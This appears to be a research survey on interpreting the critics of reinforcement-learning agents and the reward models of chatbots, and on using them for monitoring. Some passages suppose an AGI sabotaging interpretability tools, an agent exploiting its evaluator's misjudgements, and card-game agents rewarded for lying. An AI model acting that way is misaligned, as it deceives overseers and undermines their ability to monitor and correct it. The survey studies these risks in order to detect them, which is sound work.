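Values for a single goal may not be enough to determine where an action leads. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the goal is to reach the bakery, and turning left leads to either Elm Street or Oak Street. Both streets are equally far from the bakery and have a value of 0.81, so turning left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 wherever it leads. A second goal, reaching the park, can distinguish them. Elm Street is closer to the park and has a value of 0.9 for that goal, while Oak Street has a value of 0.73. If the agent values turning left at 0.81 for reaching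 the park, the turn must lead to Elm Street, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A value of about 0.73 would mean that it leads to each street half the time.

Letcher and colleagues prove conditions under which the solution is unique. With a finite number of states and no randomness, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The bakery is an exception because its simple reward creates ties, which a little random noise in the reward would break. When actions have random outcomes, the general guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states. Training on one goal with many policies or discount factors can't replace the extra goals in general.

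In practice, the method worked with fewer goals than the theory requires. In one experiment, an agent learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the world model extracted from them had an error of 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies performed almost optimally on goals the original agent had never trained on, including one that required the joints to reach a certain speed.

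The researchers also trained two agents on MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill. One learned to reach four positions and the other to reach four speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents had learned different values but had apparently stored almost the same knowledge of the world, including the same mistakes.

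P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward for every goal. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested it on very large environments, and it doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. Also, although an outsider can recover a world model by solving an equation, the agent may not contain one it could use for planning. The result is still a reason not to treat a critic as pure evaluation. Byrnes's many thought assessors might contain more knowledge than a critic with one output, since predicting sweetness, pain and other signals resembles learning values for many goals.

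### Altering the critic alone

One test could distinguish most of these cases in a machine. An engineer freezes the world model and records what it generates for a fixed set of situations, including predicted feelings and any statements about itself. She then changes the critic so that it gives cake a negative value, runs the world model on the same situations again, and watches what the agent chooses. Finally, she unfreezes the world model and lets the agent keep learning.

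| What she checks | Right after the change | After more learning |
|---|---|---|
| Latents and images | The same | May shift, if the critic's gradients reach them |
| Predicted pleasure from cake | The same | The same, if eating cake still feels good |
| The belief "I like cake" | The same, and now wrong | Corrected, as the agent sees itself refuse cake |
| Gaps in knowledge | The same | New gaps, as the agent avoids bakeries |

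If altering the critic makes the agent refuse cake while everything it generates stays the same, the value guiding its choice was outside the world model. If the agent still chooses cake, something else is driving the choice. An active inference agent has no critic to alter, so the engineer would have to edit *C*, which immediately changes what the model generates from its preferences.

With a Dreamer agent, the engineer would have to retrain the actor in imagination before she saw any effect, because the actor doesn't use the critic when it acts. If the critic went on learning, it would also drift back towards its old values, because the frozen reward predictor would keep supplying the old rewards. To change the agent's preferences permanently, she would have to replace the reward predictor too, as Plan2Explore does for each new task.

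For a critic trained on many goals, P-learning could provide another check. If the critic has changed and the engineer knows the current rewards, she can extract a world model from the critic before and after the change, using the rewards that applied each time. If the two models match, what the agent values has changed but its beliefs about the world haven't. If only the second model has the left turn leading to Oak Street, the critic has acquired a new belief about the streets, which may or may not be true.

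## What the evaluator's outputs tell an inspector

An inspector can learn something from a critic by giving it a latent, such as the one an agent forms outside a bakery, and reading the number it outputs. She doesn't need a decoder and doesn't have to alter the agent, but she still has to know what the number means.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the critic's output for agents that do household tasks in a text game. The critic estimates the expected return if the agent keeps following its current policy. The agents get a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so a value of 0.6 means an estimated 60% chance of success.

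The critic estimates value under the current policy, so its output combines how good an outcome is with how likely this particular agent is to reach it. For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating cake but can open the bakery's stiff door only half the time. Standing outside then has a value of 0.5. If the agent practices until it can open the door nine times in ten, the value rises to 0.9, even though the reward for eating the cake is still 1.

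An inspector also needs something to compare the number with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" and points out that the same reward can be a great result when a network is congested and a poor one when the network is easy to manage. The usual comparison, as in WEAVER, is the *advantage*, which is the value of taking an action minus the value of the present situation. If the street outside the bakery is worth 0.6, going in is worth 0.7, and walking on is worth 0.5, then the advantage is +0.1 for going in and −0.1 for walking on. An inspector who saw only the 0.5 might think the agent was inclined to walk on, even though that action has a negative advantage.

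### What a single number hides

With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean one reward of 1 on the third step, or a reward of 0.081 on every step forever. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a way to split a value by time, so that an inspector can see when the agent expects its rewards. The method can also split the value by type of reward.

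For safety, the type probably matters more. In the 2021 post *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes imagines discovering that an AGI is thinking about its own thinking. The thought might be part of a plan to sabotage the programmers' interpretability tools or a harmless attempt to think more efficiently. Its value is high in both cases, so Byrnes concludes that a single value adds essentially nothing to the system's interpretability. This is a little too strong, because an inspector can compare the values of two plans to tell which one the agent is likely to keep, though not why.

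In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem has the same problem as the inspector. It has no concept of paintings, algebra or tax law, but must decide which thoughts to keep. The thought assessors act as translators, because each one's output refers to a signal with a known meaning even when nobody can read the thought. For example, a high output from the sweetness assessor indicates that the thought resembles earlier thoughts that were followed by sweetness.

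Byrnes calls this *ersatz interpretability*, "ersatz" meaning an inferior imitation. For him, real interpretability would mean being able to look at any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing and why. The assessors' outputs cover only a fixed list of questions, such as whether a thought has to do with eating. Designers could add outputs for monitoring that don't affect the agent's choices.

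However, each question needs its own training signal. Sugar on the tongue provides one for sweetness, but a signal for "this plan would deceive the inspector" is much harder to think of, because somebody would have to recognise the deceptions during training.

### One value for each drive

The same approach can split the main value into the separate outputs that Byrnes wants for drives such as curiosity and altruism. If the agent's reward is a sum with one part for each drive, every output can learn from its own temporal-difference error,

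δₖ = *r*ₖ + γ*V*ₖ(*s*′) − *V*ₖ(*s*),

and a fixed formula combines the outputs whenever the agent has to compare thoughts. The simplest formula is a weighted sum, *V* = *m*₁*V*₁ + *m*₂*V*₂ + …, where the weights *m* are numbers that the programmer sets. Byrnes guesses that 20 outputs instead of one would add only a few percent to the computing cost, because the outputs share nearly all of the network.

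Take an invented laboratory assistant with three drives. All the weights are 1 at first.

| Thought | Curiosity | Helping people | Following norms | Total | Total with curiosity at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the lab's old data | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Look inside a locked server | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Both rows total 0.8, but their separate outputs differ. Subtracting the first row from the second gives +0.8 for curiosity, −0.5 for helping and −0.3 for norms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RDX, an existing method that explains an agent's choice between two actions by making this comparison. The curiosity output would be just as informative if the inspector didn't know what the thought was about, or if the thought would satisfy curiosity only after a dozen intermediate steps.

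In the last column, the programmer has lowered the weight on curiosity, and the agent now clearly favours sorting the data, without any retraining. Byrnes compares this to a car's steering wheel, which has to work immediately. The formula doesn't have to be a sum. If the agent scored each thought by its lowest output, so that a high output for one drive couldn't offset a low output for another, sorting would score 0.1 and the server −0.2.

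An agent with a single value output would take much longer to adapt to the loss of a desire. In Byrnes's illustration, an alien removes a man's desire for the admiration of people he looks up to. His jokes still get laughs, but he feels nothing, so he gradually stops telling them. Much later he stops watching football. He had never realised that he watched it mainly to fit in with his friends. With separate outputs, all these activities would lose their appeal at once. They would still occur to him, because his habits of thought hadn't changed, and he might sometimes do one without thinking. Byrnes considers this acceptable because he thinks an AGI is mainly dangerous when it devises clever new plans, and he expects such planning to involve the evaluator.

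*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) tested adjustable weights on agents that play Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. The agents' critic has four outputs, for winning, challenging successfully, lying successfully and tricking opponents into false challenges. Winning earns a reward of 10 and each of the others earns 1. Setting the weight on lying to zero makes the agent ignore the reward for lying itself, and a negative weight penalises lying. The researchers report that trained agents became more honest under both settings and could still play well. These agents choose moves directly from their action values, so they have no separate actor that could lag behind a change in the weights.

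Coup is an unusually easy case, because the game program knows every player's cards and can identify every lie. Despite its name, the lying output predicts only successful lies, because failed lies are neither rewarded nor penalized. It would be low for a lie that opponents were certain to catch, even if the agent was about to tell it for some other reason.

Changing the weights also makes the outputs less accurate, because they describe results under the old behaviour. The laboratory assistant's 0.1 for curiosity might come from its habit of reading interesting files as it sorts them. If it stops doing that when curiosity counts for less, the true figure falls to zero, and the output is too high until the evaluator learns the change. Keane and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, the weighted total converges to the correct value for the weights used in training. The proof doesn't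 cover outputs whose weight was zero in training, which a programmer might want to switch on later.

### How accurate the readings are

Gao and colleagues tested whether a critic's values distinguish good actions from bad ones. Their agent is a language model that plays ALFWorld, a text game with tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent proposed four actions. The researchers tried each distinct action in a copy of the game, used the critic to value the resulting state, and had the agent take the action that led to the highest value. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% when it took the action it had proposed most often.

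Some of the improvement could have come from spotting an action that finished the task. When the researchers used the extra lookahead only to spot such actions, the agent succeeded in 59.5% of games, so most of the gain came from judging intermediate steps.

The critic did much worse on individual comparisons. At randomly chosen states, the researchers estimated the chance of success after each action by playing the rest of the game three times. The estimates differed for 195 pairs of actions.

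| Pairs | Ordered correctly by the critic |
|---|---|
| All 195 | 57% |
| Smaller half of the gaps between the critic's values | 53% |
| Largest quarter of the gaps | 71% |
| One action succeeded every time and the other never did | 11 of 12 |

An overall accuracy of 57% is only slightly better than chance, which seems hard to reconcile with the gain of 13.5 points. Part of the explanation is that the critic assigned nearly equal values to the two actions in most choices, with a typical difference of just 0.008. Confusing two such actions does little harm, and avoiding a few disastrous ones can save the game.

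The estimates are also noisy. Suppose one action has a true success rate of 60% and another has 50%. If each gets three attempts and their results differ, the better action will have more successes only about 63% of the time. Even a perfect critic would therefore score about 63% on pairs like this.

An inspector should pay more attention to large differences between readings than to small ones. In ScienceWorld, a harder game, one task is to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on the air doesn't end the game, but air can't be put in a box. The critics valued this step at 0.03 to 0.34, and going to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. The agent succeeded in none of 24 attempts after focusing on the air, and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway. Late in training, among pairs of actions with the largest value gaps and different outcomes, the higher-valued action was the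 better one 84% of the time. For smaller gaps, accuracy was close to chance.

Gao and colleagues use this pattern to decide how far to trust the critic during training. They group comparisons by the size of the gap and check how well recent comparisons in each group predicted real outcomes. An inspector could keep a similar record and attach an error rate to each reading.

An inspector will often have to read the critic on imagined states, because trying out a dangerous plan could cause the harm she wants to prevent. The readings then also depend on the world model. When a trained world model predicted the result of each action in ALFWorld, choosing by the critic's values gave 66.4% success instead of 70.4%. The world model predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects. The critic's value for opening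 an unexplored cupboard therefore depends partly on a guess about what is inside.

All these figures measure how well the critic predicts success. Even a critic that predicts success badly can help an inspector learn what the agent is trying to do. If a brain-like AGI's evaluator gives a hopeless plan a high score, the agent may well try it, so the score can be a good predictor of the agent's choice even though it overestimates the reward.

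### Context, hunger and time

An evaluator assesses a whole thought, so an inspector who presents only the concept of cake may get a number that applies to no real situation. The same concept can also deserve a different value in a daydream than in a plan. Seth Herd makes this point about freedom in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. If imagining freedom were as rewarding as pursuing it, a person could satisfy herself by thinking and would never get anything done.

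*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) shows that a critic can misjudge a state when it doesn't account for context. An agent had to balance a pole on a cart under either weak or strong gravity. A critic with a separate output for each gravity level learned two different values for the starting position, while a critic with one shared output learned a value between them that was wrong for both levels. The inspector can reduce this problem by presenting the concept in many complete thoughts and reporting the range of values. She also has to check that the latents contain the relevant context.

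The body's needs change the readings too. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats that had learned that a cue predicts food. After the rats ate their fill, the cue triggered less dopamine release, even before it was paired again with the now less desirable food. This happened whether they had eaten enough of that particular food or were full in general.

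Separate outputs for each drive would help an inspector. *Reward Bases* presents a model of the brain that learns a value for each type of reward and weights it by the animal's physiological state. Unlike standard temporal-difference learning, the model reproduces the general pattern of dopamine responses in rats that had eaten their fill of either food or sucrose. If a machine worked this way and its weighting formula were public, an inspector could take one set of readings and calculate the total for any level of hunger. With a single output, she would have to repeat the readings in every state.

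Readings also go out of date as the agent learns. When Gao and colleagues stopped updating the world model but kept training the rest of the agent, the accuracy of the comparisons with the largest gaps was 53% to 64% late in training, compared with 88% to 93% with continued updates. Herd lists changing values and changing representations among the problems his proposal leaves open. The inspector can repeat her readings on a fixed set of situations, but she needs to re-encode the original observations with the current world model each time, because a saved latent may no longer represent the same thing.

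Unfamiliar plans are harder to deal with because the evaluator has no experience of where they lead. The critic that Langosco and colleagues studied had learned to value the end wall instead of the coin, and nothing in its training levels could have revealed the mistake. More varied training helps. The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still learned the wrong goal, but methods that concentrate on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust.

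A capable agent could make the problem worse by searching for plans that score well, since some plans score well only because the evaluator misjudges them. For this reason, Byrnes thinks the thought generator and the assessors partly work against each other. He once tried not to cry when his boss shouted at him, but his assessors predicted crying and he cried anyway. But he can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. If his interpretation is right, an assessor's output is harder to fake than a spoken answer, but a person or machine can still influence it indirectly.

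An output used only for monitoring should face less of this pressure, because the agent gains nothing by raising it. It could still be wrong about a new plan. Byrnes asks whether people could trust an output that gave a powerful AGI's plan almost no chance of violating human norms. He considers this essentially the same question as whether the AGI has learned the goals its designers intended.

### Whether behaviour follows the critic

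Even a perfect reading of the critic is useful only if the critic is connected to what the agent does. Herd argues that this connection is strong in people, suggesting that human preferences may largely be the outputs of a critic and that the critic governs most human behaviour. On this account, a person who values freedom has a critic that responds to her concept of freedom. If brain-like AGI works similarly, its critic would be simpler to inspect than all its knowledge and habits. Herd acknowledges that the direct evidence comes mostly from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead, and that his extension to abstract ideas goes beyond that evidence.

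One reader objected that heroin would excite his reward system enormously, but he doesn't want any. He thought everything he had learned had stored this fact about his values in his actor, so someone who examined only his reward circuits would miss it.

This is a good argument against reading values from the reward signal, but a weaker one against reading them from the critic. The reward system's response to heroin would occur only if the person took it. The critic's current output for the thought of heroin could be neutral, like Byrnes's response to the thought of cocaine, or negative. Herd replied that the thought of taking heroin usually brings up withdrawal and a ruined life, which the critic rates very badly. If those consequences don't come to mind, he expects the outcome to depend on the critic's rating of the drug itself. An inspector would need to read the value the critic assigns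 to the thoughts the person actually has.

The two agreed about more than the example suggests. Herd accepts that the critic may play no part in a habitual action until it is over, or may play none at all. But the critic trained the habit, and he thinks it directly controls the choice when a person imagines an outcome before acting. So in a brain-like agent, the critic should be a better guide to deliberate plans than to routine behaviour.

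An experiment with mice shows that an animal's actions may not match its evaluation of a reward. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* describes two groups of mice that received two rewards, one of which the researchers had made unpleasant with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The injections then stopped, and the mice had five more days of training with both rewards. Both groups kept licking less for the devalued reward and checking for it less often. One group also adjusted how much it pressed the lever, but the other seemed to keep pressing regardless of the reward's value. The second group's licking would have given an inspector a fair idea of how those mice evaluated the reward, but would have misled her about how much they would press the lever.

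The clearest case of a machine's actor and critic disagreeing is Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, whose critic rated the wall most highly while its actor ran straight through it. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong like this even if the critic had learned the true values. Training only makes the actor favour what the critic rates highly in the situations that come up, and several rules can fit those situations.

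Gao and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement is also common in familiar situations. At 8,042 decision points in ALFWorld, they compared the action the agent proposed most often with the one whose predicted result the critic valued most. The two matched at only 44% of these points. Many of the mismatches must have been trivial, because the gaps between values were usually small, but some mattered. After one round of training towards the critic's choices, the agent acting alone succeeded in 65.3% of games, up from 57.1%. Training towards its own most common choices made no difference, so the critic's values had contained useful information that the actor wasn't yet using.

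An inspector can also check whether the critic describes the actor correctly by running the actor many times from the same state and comparing the average return with the critic's value. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) does this for a set of control problems with known solutions and finds that the two mostly match well. However, the actor's choices were much closer to the ideal in one problem than in another, yet its results were further from the ideal. Small errors can matter a great deal in some states, so counting how often the actor and critic agree is not enough.

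The CoinRun agent might pass a check of its reward predictions on ordinary levels, because a critic can predict reward correctly for the wrong reason. To find the reason, an inspector has to change one detail of a situation at a time and see how the critic's output changes, as *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does with a critic trained on the game Crafter.

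## Testing what the evaluator responds to, and changing it

Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures, and has to eat, drink and sleep. In each episode, the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. One of the hardest achievements is mining a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe.

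### Changing one detail at a time

In a counterfactual test, the inspector takes a situation from the agent's experience, changes one detail, and predicts whether the critic will give the changed version a higher or lower value. She then compares the critic's outputs for the two versions. After repeating this for many situations, she calculates the percentage of her predictions that were correct.

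In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen ran such tests on an agent that had learned to play Crafter through PPO, a common algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. They froze a copy of the agent after 10 billion training steps and had it play 10,000 episodes to supply the test situations. It mined a diamond in 35% of the episodes.

A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward would give a higher value to any scene with a diamond in it. To test whether this critic had learned more, the researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent faced a diamond with an iron pickaxe, just before mining its first diamond of the episode. They made three more versions of each by removing the pickaxe, replacing all visible diamonds with stone, or doing both. The critic gave the original version the highest value in 95.6% of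 cases, compared with the 25% expected if it ranked the four versions at random.

| What the critic should value most | Situations | Predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond together with an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron together with a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant rather than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water, when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
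| A visible cow, when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

For the last two rows, the researchers measured how much the value fell when they removed all the water or cows from view. They predicted that the fall would be largest when the agent had little health and no water or food left. The value the critic assigns to water therefore usually depends on thirst, much as how much a monkey values peanuts depends on how many it has eaten.

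The critic's values start high and drop to nearly zero as an episode goes on, which makes sense because each achievement pays only once. The agent has no memory, so the critic must estimate the remaining reward from the current observation. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it used the inventory. To test this, they took one observation from a fifth of the way through each episode and another from four-fifths of the way through, then swapped the inventories. In 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs, both scenes had a lower value with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

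Getting an item that the agent works hard for usually lowers the critic's value, because the reward for getting it is gone. This drop can hide other effects. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe. A wrong ranking in a test like this doesn't prove that the critic hasn't learned the rule being tested.

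The altered situations can also mislead. The agent can mine stone too, so stone isn't a neutral replacement for a diamond. A beginner's surroundings may rarely occur with a veteran's inventory in play, and a critic's output for that combination may be unreliable. The diamond test also used only moments when the agent was about to succeed, so it doesn't show how the critic values a diamond on the far side of a cave.

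This critic's input is an observation rather than a world-model latent. The observation is a list of symbols for the visible terrain, creatures, inventory and bodily needs, and the network has to work out both what the situation is and how good it is. The critic has evidently learned some facts about Crafter, and Naderi and colleagues conclude that it contains an implicit world model. But a single weight on the combination of diamond and pickaxe would be enough to pass the diamond test, which doesn't require the critic to predict what happens next.

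Someone inspecting an agent with a separate world model would have to choose between changing the observation and changing the latent. Changing the observation tests the encoder and the critic together. The inspector could test the critic alone by changing the latent directly, but this might create a latent that the encoder would never produce.

### Why most episodes ended in lava

In 69% of the 10,000 episodes, the agent died by walking into lava. It died this way in 78% of episodes when it had already mined a diamond and 64% when it hadn't. Just before it entered the lava, its food, water or energy had almost always dropped to 2 or less out of 9, although its health was still full in 57% of cases. The critic's value was negative in 72% of cases.

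The rewards explain how a value could be negative. Suppose the agent has completed every achievement, loses a point of health on the next step, and recovers it 20 steps later. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the two changes are worth

−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018.

Losing health and later recovering it leaves the agent slightly worse off in this way. Lava ends the episode without a negative reward, so an agent with nothing left to gain does slightly better by walking into it.

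Naderi and colleagues then trained a new agent with an extra reward of −2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava, and it mined diamonds and ate plants much more often than the original. The critic's negative values had suggested a problem with the rewards, whereas someone who only watched the original agent play might have blamed its deaths on clumsiness.

The experiment doesn't show that the negative values themselves sent the agent into the lava. The penalty changed what both the actor and the critic learned, and the researchers trained only one agent under each set of rewards. In 28% of cases, the original critic gave a value of zero or more just before the agent entered the lava. Interpreting the other 72% would require knowing how often the value is negative at similar moments when the agent stays out of the lava.

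### Attribution

Attribution divides a single value among the features that produced it. The inspector supplies a situation and gets a positive or negative number for each feature. A common method multiplies the feature's activity by the critic's sensitivity to it:

*A*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*V*/∂*x*ᵢ

For the earlier critic with weights of 1 on cake and −2 on spoiled, attribution divides a spoiled cake's value of −1 into +1 for the cake and −2 for the spoilage.

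Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, applied attribution to an agent that plays CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ignored the coin. They reduced the network's activity to a small number of features, many of which corresponded to objects in the game, and then showed how each feature affected the value estimate and the choice of action. This helped to explain individual mistakes, including a failure in which an obstacle was temporarily hidden from view. At other moments the value estimate was wrong because the network had detected an object that wasn't there, but these errors were too brief to affect the agent's actions. Hilton and colleagues also edited the network's weights by hand.

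Attribution can fail when features can substitute for each other. Suppose *V* is cream plus sugar, capped at 1, and a cake has 1 unit of each. Slightly reducing either ingredient doesn't change *V*, so both get an attribution of zero. Even removing one completely leaves *V* at 1. The inspector has to remove both to discover that the critic responds to either.

An attribution map can also look more convincing than it should. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cite a finding that some methods produce believable maps of the important parts of an image even when the network's weights are random. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of a Minecraft agent, warns more generally that techniques for interpreting vision networks often don't work on vision-based reinforcement-learning agents.

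### Images chosen with the critic's help

Images chosen using a critic's output can reveal something about the critic. Rupprecht and colleagues start with a trained agent and about 10,000 frames of its play. They train a generator on these frames, decode a random latent into a new frame, and repeatedly adjust the latent until the agent assigns the frame a high value. The same method can search for low values, or for situations in which one action is much better than another.

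Rupprecht and colleagues tried this on Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. Their agent had no separate critic, but it estimated a value for each action. When the researchers searched for frames in which a particular action had a high value, many of the frames showed the submarine almost out of oxygen. The only sensible action then is to go up, but the search produced such frames for every other action too. The agent apparently hadn't learned that it needed to surface. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it died mainly from suffocation.

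They also trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. The images with the lowest values showed traffic lights, junctions and other cars, but never a person about to be hit. When the researchers moved the agent to a simulator where people looked at their phones while crossing, the agent ran them over.

The missing pedestrians were weaker evidence than the oxygen. The generator was trained on the agent's own experience, which would have included few near-collisions with people, so it may have been unable to draw one. The same gap in the training data could explain both this and the agent's failure to respond to pedestrians. The second simulator was needed to show that the agent was dangerous.

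This kind of search can also produce artefacts. When Rupprecht and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly instead of a generator's latent, they got patterns that scored highly but looked nothing like the game. They tried several standard ways of keeping the images realistic, and none worked. An agent learns values only from the frames it encounters, so its outputs for other arrays of pixels are more or less arbitrary, and a search for the highest output tends to find arrays where they happen to be high.

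The generator limits the search to images that resemble the game, and a penalty keeps the latent close to those the generator was trained to decode. But the generator also has to draw the details that matter to the agent. To test this, agents played while seeing only the generator's reconstruction of each frame. In Pong, the agent's score fell from its normal 14 to −8 with an ordinary generator, which tended to leave out the tiny ball, and returned to 14 with a generator trained to focus on whatever affected the agent's choices. In Q*bert, even the improved generator reduced the score from 64 to 31, so its images of that game may leave out something important.

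An agent with a world model already has latents and perhaps a decoder, so an inspector could search its latents without training a separate generator. This creates another problem, because the critic reads the latent and not the decoded image. Take the earlier critic *V* = 0.6 *z*₁ + 0.8 *z*₂, with a decoder that draws only *z*₁. If the inspector maximises

*V* − ½(*z*₁² + *z*₂²),

where the second term is the penalty, the search ends at *z*₁ = 0.6 and *z*₂ = 0.8. The value there is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The image shows the 0.6 units of cream, but most of the value comes from *z*₂, which isn't in the picture. Rupprecht and colleagues' method avoids this because their agents see the decoded frame itself.

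The search can target a change in value as well as a single high or low value. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about interpreting agents, describes generating sequences in which the value suddenly drops, to find unexpected failures. The same method was less informative about the agent's individual hidden neurons, most of which were hard to interpret.

### Evaluators in language models

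The most widely used evaluators of this general kind are probably the *reward models* that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers usually start with a trained language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next word or word fragment, with a small head that outputs one number. They then train the whole network on pairs of responses for which people have said which one they prefer. If the two scores are *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the model's estimated probability that people prefer the first response is

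*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

Only differences between a reward model's scores matter, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A reward model scores the text it is given, whereas a critic also predicts what will happen later. But in both, the head takes as input latents that other training has largely shaped.

With text, an inspector can sometimes test every possible input. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or word fragment) in each model's vocabulary as an answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. Scoring them all avoided the risk that a search would get stuck or lead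 to an artefact.

The rankings differed a great deal between models, even when the same developer had trained them, and common words tended to score too highly. Words for gay people, Black people and Jews received consistently low scores, possibly because training against harmful responses had taught the models to penalise the words themselves. In one Gemma-based model, "pathologist" scored nearly as badly as "killers". These results come from one-word answers, but the researchers found similar biases when they searched for longer ones.

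*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the differences between reward models to the language models they were built on. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about achievement. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 were about achievement.

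The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, before anyone had trained them on human preferences. It persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data. So these reward models inherited part of their values from networks that had only learned to predict text, which is an exception to a clean separation between knowledge and value. An inspector who compared the two original models' outputs would have learned something about how the reward models would judge, though she couldn't have been sure which differences would survive the later training.

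Other researchers analyze the reward model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. *SAFER* (2025) compares the features active in preferred and rejected responses, and has a language model rate the safety relevance of those that differ most. It then tests the selected features by using them to alter the preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that people can trace each score to a few features.

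A feature that correlates with high reward may have little to do with why the reward is high. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports one feature that responds clearly to mathematical notation, and another that responds to words such as "think" and "remember" but also to common function words. The differences between the two classes of response were modest and spread over many features, and the researchers don't claim that these features cause good reasoning. As the title suggests, a feature might separate the classes because it detects whether a solution is complete.

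Some language models without a value head also carry information about value. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network (a probe) to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of the activations as with all of them. They then set the most important 1% to zero, in one layer at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems.

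| Entries set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| 1% most important for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| 1% most important for predicting success | 20.3% |

Xu and colleagues compared different kinds of task in only one layer, where the change hardly affected the model's recall of facts. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen entries may simply be ones with unusually large activity. Mathematical reasoning also takes many steps, so general damage might hurt it more than it hurts one-word factual answers. The weights that turned the activity into a value belonged to the researchers' probe rather than to the language model. The experiment shows that the model carries information about its chance of success, but not that it stores an evaluation that guides its behavior.

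### Combining generation, evaluation and intervention

Suppose that an inspector finds an entry in an agent's latent to which the critic is very sensitive, and doesn't know what it stands for. She could proceed as follows:

1. She decodes the latent of a cake, raises the entry, and decodes it again. If mould appears, the entry probably has something to do with spoilage.
2. She gives both latents to the critic. If the value falls from 1 to −1, the critic treats whatever the entry represents as bad.
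3. She puts a real spoiled cake in front of the agent, checks that the same entry rises, and watches what the agent does.

The last step guards against latents that would never occur naturally and against a decoder that draws mould for the wrong reason. When the results disagree, the pattern of disagreement suggests where to look next.

| Image | Value | Choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
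| Changes | Changes | Changes | The agent recognises the detail, and its evaluation probably affects its choice |
| Changes | Same | Same | The agent recognises the detail but is indifferent to it here |
| Same | Changes | Changes | The critic responds to something the decoder doesn't draw |
| Changes | Changes | Same | The actor doesn't follow the critic here, or the difference is too small to matter |
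| Changes | Same | Changes | The actor has a habit, or there is another evaluator |

Rupprecht and colleagues came close to this procedure in their work on the driving agent. They generated scenes with low values, noticed that something was missing, and tested their suspicion in a new environment.

### Setting a value by hand

An engineer who can find a concept and the weight that gives it value could also change that weight. Byrnes has proposed doing this to a brain-like AGI. His analogy is a person whose greatest hero says that the moon is wonderful. The person becomes a fan of the moon, spends more time looking at it, and might collect moon-themed cards or volunteer for a lunar mission. The hero's statement mainly changes the value of the concept, and the new value carries over to every thought that includes the moon.

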